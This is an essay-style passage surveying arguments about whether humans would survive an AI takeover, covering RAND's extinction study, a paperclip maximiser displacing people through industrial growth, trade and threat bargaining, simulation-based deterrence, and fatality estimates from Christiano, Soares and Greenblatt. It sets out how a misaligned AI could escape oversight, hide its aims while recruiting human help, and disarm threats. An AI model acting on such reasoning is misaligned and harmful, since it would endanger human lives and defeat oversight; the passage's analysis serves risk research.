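*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives an example in which a safety system prevents an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody stops the research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the system and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, the survivors might have banned the technology.

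Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three sorts of reply. One is the optimistic reply that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. They answer that safety, unlike destruction, needs precision, and that even if safety kept pace with the danger on average, a brief period of weak safety could be fatal.

A supporter of mitigation would prepare to limit the damage from an AI failure. Critics accept ordinary precautions like these, but point out that the same fallible people would have to make them work, and that nobody could undo human extinction.

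Other critics say that the argument puts too much weight on the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. If they do, the first successful attack will be on the town and will kill more people than the attack on the village would have, but they should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an early AI disaster might prevent later ones, whereas the attack on the village would certainly not prevent the attacks on the town and city.

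So it matters a lot whether accidents make people stop. Suppose that without a certain safety measure, a small accident is sure to happen, and humanity then has a 50% chance of extinction unless the accident leads to a lasting ban. The measure would prevent the accident and reduce the chance of extinction to 40%. Leaving aside the accident's victims, the measure does more harm than good only if the accident had more than a 20% chance of leading to the ban.

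The record so far gives little reason to expect that from a minor accident. Four months after the Hugging Face breach, the House still hadn't passed the AI Kill Switch Act, and companies kept releasing stronger models. A disaster that killed thousands of people might have a much larger effect, or it might lead only to a few new rules and a redesigned product, as car accidents usually do.

The argument also applies only to safety measures that, like a climber's chalk, encourage people to take greater risks. A better monitor may give a company the confidence to build a stronger AI, but a treaty that limits training restricts how strong the AI can become. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that could follow from their argument.

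## If the plans failed, would anyone be left alive?

An AI that had beaten every plan could do what it liked with people, but it wouldn't necessarily kill them. Somani and colleagues define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An agent that spent a week stealing computing power could fit that definition without anybody dying. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes three ways an AI takeover could be a catastrophe. People might lose control over their future, lose the capacity to lead flourishing lives, or die out. The first two would leave people alive who might one day recover.

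### How hard would extinction be?

Vermeer led a RAND study of this question, published in May 2025. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

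They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, which is much harder to bring about than the end of civilisation. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An AI would have to kill more than 99.99995% of the world's eight billion people to leave fewer than 4,000 survivors.

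The team examined three threats:

- *Nuclear weapons.* They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction, because people are too numerous and live in too many places.
- *Pathogens.* They couldn't tell whether extinction was likely, but they couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle for the AI would be communities that cut themselves off from everyone else.
- *Geoengineering*, meaning deliberate changes to the climate. This could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable, although it was unclear how an AI would help to bring that about.

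Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to achieve but not impossible. To succeed, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after people were gone.

A self-sufficient maximiser might well have every item on that list except the objective. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report found that extinction would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome." But this finding covers only the three threats in the study, each of which would take a deliberate effort, so it is little guide to what would happen if an AI built factories on everybody's farmland without intending to kill anyone.

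*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, makes a different objection, that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want and instead show enough strength to make people stop resisting. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. That is about 0.013% of the population, and the same share of humanity today would be roughly a million people. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

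The comparison is rough, because the Dutch had already been fighting for several days and could expect most of the population to survive a surrender. People who thought surrender meant extinction might go on fighting. Even so, the reply is right that RAND set the bar very high, since an AI could take control long before it could reach the last isolated village.

In a comment under the reply, its author adds that an AI in control would not need to hurry, since it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. This weakens RAND's most reassuring finding. If 1,000 communities hid themselves well and the AI found only 1% of those remaining each year, about 900 would still be free after ten years, but the expected number after 1,000 years would be 0.04.

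An AI with unlimited time would still need a reason to look for them.

### Death as a side effect

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares tries to explain why an AI that is completely indifferent to people would kill them. He compares humanity with horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. This happened without anyone hating horses, because their owners had found something more useful to spend the money on. Most of the horses that remain are kept because somebody likes having them around.

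A maximiser would use land, energy and materials to make paperclips. If its mines, power stations and factories covered 1% of the world's land and doubled in area every year, they would cover all of it in less than seven years. Farming would probably collapse well before then, because the factories would take the best land early and their pollution and waste heat would affect the rest.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with Soares about much of this but accepts that rapid industrial growth could wreck the climate. He finds this more plausible than another of Soares's examples, in which the AI surrounds the Sun with machines to collect its energy and the Earth freezes. In either case people would die without the AI planning to kill them, so they would not be safe just because it lacked the objective on RAND's list.

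### One part in two billion

The Earth is a very small target for sunlight. Its radius is about 6,370 kilometres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 million kilometres, so the share of the Sun's output that reaches it is:

πr² ÷ 4πd² = (6,370 ÷ 150,000,000)² ÷ 4 = about one part in 2.2 billion

Some people find it encouraging that a maximiser could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and still collect almost all of the Sun's energy.

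But the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries enough energy to make more than eight trillion paperclips every second. It delivers about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ joules a second, and the steel for a small paperclip, which weighs about a gram, takes around 20,000 joules to make. A machine whose only goal is paperclips has no reason to give those up just because it is making many more elsewhere. Similarly, somebody with $2.2 billion could spare a dollar for any stranger, but no particular stranger can count on getting it unless the billionaire has some reason to give it.

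Keeping the Earth livable would take sunlight from the AI. Christiano thinks it would also delay the AI's expansion, probably by about a month. Because distant galaxies are moving out of reach, a later start would leave the AI with slightly less matter. He estimates that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources in total. If the AI could otherwise make 10⁴⁰ clips, even a trillionth of its resources would be enough for 10²⁸ clips.

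People would survive only if keeping them alive led to more paperclips than the maximiser could make from the resources they used. Those resources would be a tiny share of its wealth, so almost any real benefit might be enough.

### Trade and work

People might offer to work for the AI or sell it things. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that chooses between trading with people and stealing from them, and argues that even a hostile AI stronger than people might take only some of what they make. A patient AI might even have to pay in advance for goods it would otherwise steal. Human rulers have sometimes behaved this way, because a ruler who expects to stay for a long time does better by taxing farmers than by ruining them.

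This works only while people make something the AI can't get with fewer resources without them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines this problem using bargaining theory, in which each side's share depends on what it would get without a deal. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, the two sides choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback.

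Suppose the AI and humanity can produce 100 units of goods together. People need 10 units to stay alive and would get nothing without a deal.

| What the AI could produce alone | People's share in Nash's solution | The most any deal could leave them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 5 | 10 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 5 |

In the last row, people and the AI still produce more together than the AI could alone, but no deal the AI would accept can keep people alive. The AI's situation moves down the table as it builds better robots. It would have a reason to keep some workers alive only while its machines depended on them.

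A maximiser could gain more by taking people's land than by trading with them. Economists often point out that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this compares trading with leaving the other country alone. If a family's work was worth 50 clips a day to the AI, and solar panels on the family's farm would produce 5,000, the AI would get more clips by trading with the family than by ignoring them, but far more by evicting them.

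### Threats

People might instead threaten to destroy something the maximiser wanted. In principle, even quite a weak threat could work. If the maximiser had to give up one part in 2.2 billion of its resources to spare the Earth, that would be better for it than accepting a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything.

But the maximiser would weigh giving in against getting rid of the people making the threat. A threat would protect them only if they could still carry it out while under attack, or if it would take effect automatically after they died. They would have to prepare it before they lost control, and hide it from an AI that might be running the factory that made the parts. If the AI later found a way to disarm the device, it would have no reason to keep its side of the bargain.

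The maximiser might also refuse to bargain at all. Others have less reason to threaten an agent that never gives in, and Soares has suggested that a smart AI would refuse to give in. A maximiser would adopt this policy if it expected the policy to save more paperclips than would be lost when threats were occasionally carried out.

The ability to threaten an AI could even make people less safe. Soares argues that humans who had built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing everybody would be easier than guarding against this for ever. Someone replying to him pointed out that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, using few resources compared with the food and energy people need anyway. That is a good answer to the claim that people would be too dangerous to keep, but a maximiser would still have to spend resources on both the people and the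 guards, and it would get no clips in return.

### Who else might be watching?

A maximiser couldn't be sure that it was the most powerful agent in existence. It might meet an alien civilisation that cared about humans and was willing to trade for their survival. Soares accepts that an AI might save records of people's brains and sell them to aliens. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) addresses an unfriendly AI directly and argues that it has several instrumental reasons not to exterminate humanity.

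However, the maximiser would have no reason to keep more than aliens would trade for. If they wanted to meet humans, it might keep a few thousand people in a sealed habitat, or only records of their brains, and still take the Earth.

David Matolcsi makes the most detailed proposal of this kind in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose a human civilisation does build a safe superintelligence and spreads through space. It could use a small share of its resources to simulate worlds that are about to build AI, realistically enough to fool a young AI that had just taken over. If the AI stopped other dangerous AIs from appearing, bound itself never to harm people, and left them free on their simulated Earth, the simulators would give it ten real planets. If it harmed them, or delayed its promise so it could first test whether its world was real, it would get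 none.

A maximiser that had taken over the real Earth would then have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability that it is. Sparing people costs it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is simulated, so it should spare them when:

10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11, or about 9%

Unlike most arguments for mercy, this one works on a machine that cares only about paperclips. The simulators are offering it a reward rather than threatening it.

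However, p may not be that high. Soares doubts that the civilisations that succeed would have the resources to rescue those that fail. If humanity's success depended on 75 independent lucky events, each with an even chance, there would be one success for about 4 × 10²² failures. The successful civilisation couldn't obtain even one star for each of the others by trading away everything it had. Matolcsi replies that the present odds are probably not that bad, and that in any case the calculation should start from humanity's prospects 200 years ago, when far more histories were still possible.

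Soares also objects that the successful civilisation might prefer to use its planets for something else. Matolcsi has promised to put resources into the plan if he lives to see that future, and he needs only a few people to agree with him. But the maximiser would be basing its decision on a guess about people who may never exist. It could also imagine simulators who would reward it for something quite different. Matolcsi thinks that humanity's descendants would have the best reason to simulate this moment in history, which is plausible but doesn't establish a value for p.

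The plan also wouldn't save anyone who died in the takeover or give people back control of their future. Matolcsi presents it as a way for friends and their children to survive on one planet, and still wants to prevent a takeover by ordinary means.

### Would an AI care even a little?

Christiano's case for survival depends mainly on the AI not being a pure maximiser. In a reply to Soares's essay, he put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, rather than 99%. Because the AI would give up so little by sparing people, even a very weak preference for their survival could outweigh the benefit of taking their resources.

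A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, and doesn't know of any plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't care about humans at all.

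Soares answered that the essay was about an utterly indifferent AI, and that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it good values. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans, but it might then build the version it preferred instead of keeping the people who already existed. Someone who loves nature might redesign it so that animals no longer suffered, and the result would not be the nature that existed before. An AI that had learned to value human approval might fill a computer with simulated people praising its work.

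Christiano's argument is stronger for an AI trained on human writing, because what the AI learned about people's values would probably have some effect on its goals. Soares found a real gap in it, though, because a weak preference helps only if it is about actual people and leads the AI to keep them alive. Nobody can check either condition in an AI that hasn't been built.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, tried to put numbers on the disagreement. If misaligned AIs took over, Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average, and that there would be about a 25% chance of extinction. The chance of extinction has three parts:

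- About 15% comes from industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, but allows that the motive might not be enough. The AIs might be impatient, be racing each other, or simply never get round to it.
- About 5% comes from the takeover itself, since killing people might help the AIs to win or to keep power.
- About 4% comes from AIs that actively want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounts to the same thing.

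A slight motive helps only with the first of these. An AI at war would not accept defeat to save people it barely cared about. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few days' advantage could decide which one got nearly everything.

Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. One reader who accepted the general reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The estimates still help in comparing people's opinions. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10%. Anyone who accepts both Hubinger's estimate and Greenblatt's 25%, and thinks extinction would require a takeover, must put the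 chance of a takeover above 40%. Franzen is more worried that people will use AI to oppress and kill each other.

There is less disagreement about the paperclip maximiser. Greenblatt writes that if AIs had effectively all the power, didn't care about people and had no outside incentive to keep them alive, everyone would die. The thought experiment rules out the "messy" preferences that Christiano describes. The remaining hope is that the maximiser would expect someone else to reward it for keeping people alive.

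### Remote refuges

People could also prepare refuges where a small group might outlast a disaster, such as a bunker or a remote island with its own food and power. Refuges would defend well against some of the dangers in the RAND study, where isolated communities were the biggest obstacle to killing everyone. They would be most useful if an AI attacked while it still depended on human workers. Without them, its machines would eventually fail, and the people in the refuges could come out.

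Those people would still be in danger. If 800,000 survivors were spread evenly over the world's land, there would be about one per 190 square kilometres. The RAND report warns that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, even a natural one. A few thousand people in a refuge with seeds, tools and medical supplies would have a much better chance than the same number scattered at random.

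A self-sufficient maximiser would have no more reason to spare a refuge than to spare the rest of the Earth. Because a refuge is small, the AI would give up few resources by leaving it alone, but it would also need little effort to take it. Remoteness would gain the inhabitants little time. If the AI's factories doubled in area every year, they would go from covering half of the world's land to covering all of it in one year, so people on the most distant island might outlive those near the first factory by only a few years.

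Leaving the Earth would not help much either. At the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, about 17 kilometres a second, a ship would take around 75,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star, and a maximiser with better engines could get there first. Hiding would protect people only from an AI that was searching for them. A maximiser would eventually dig up an island for its metal, whether or not it knew that people were living underneath.
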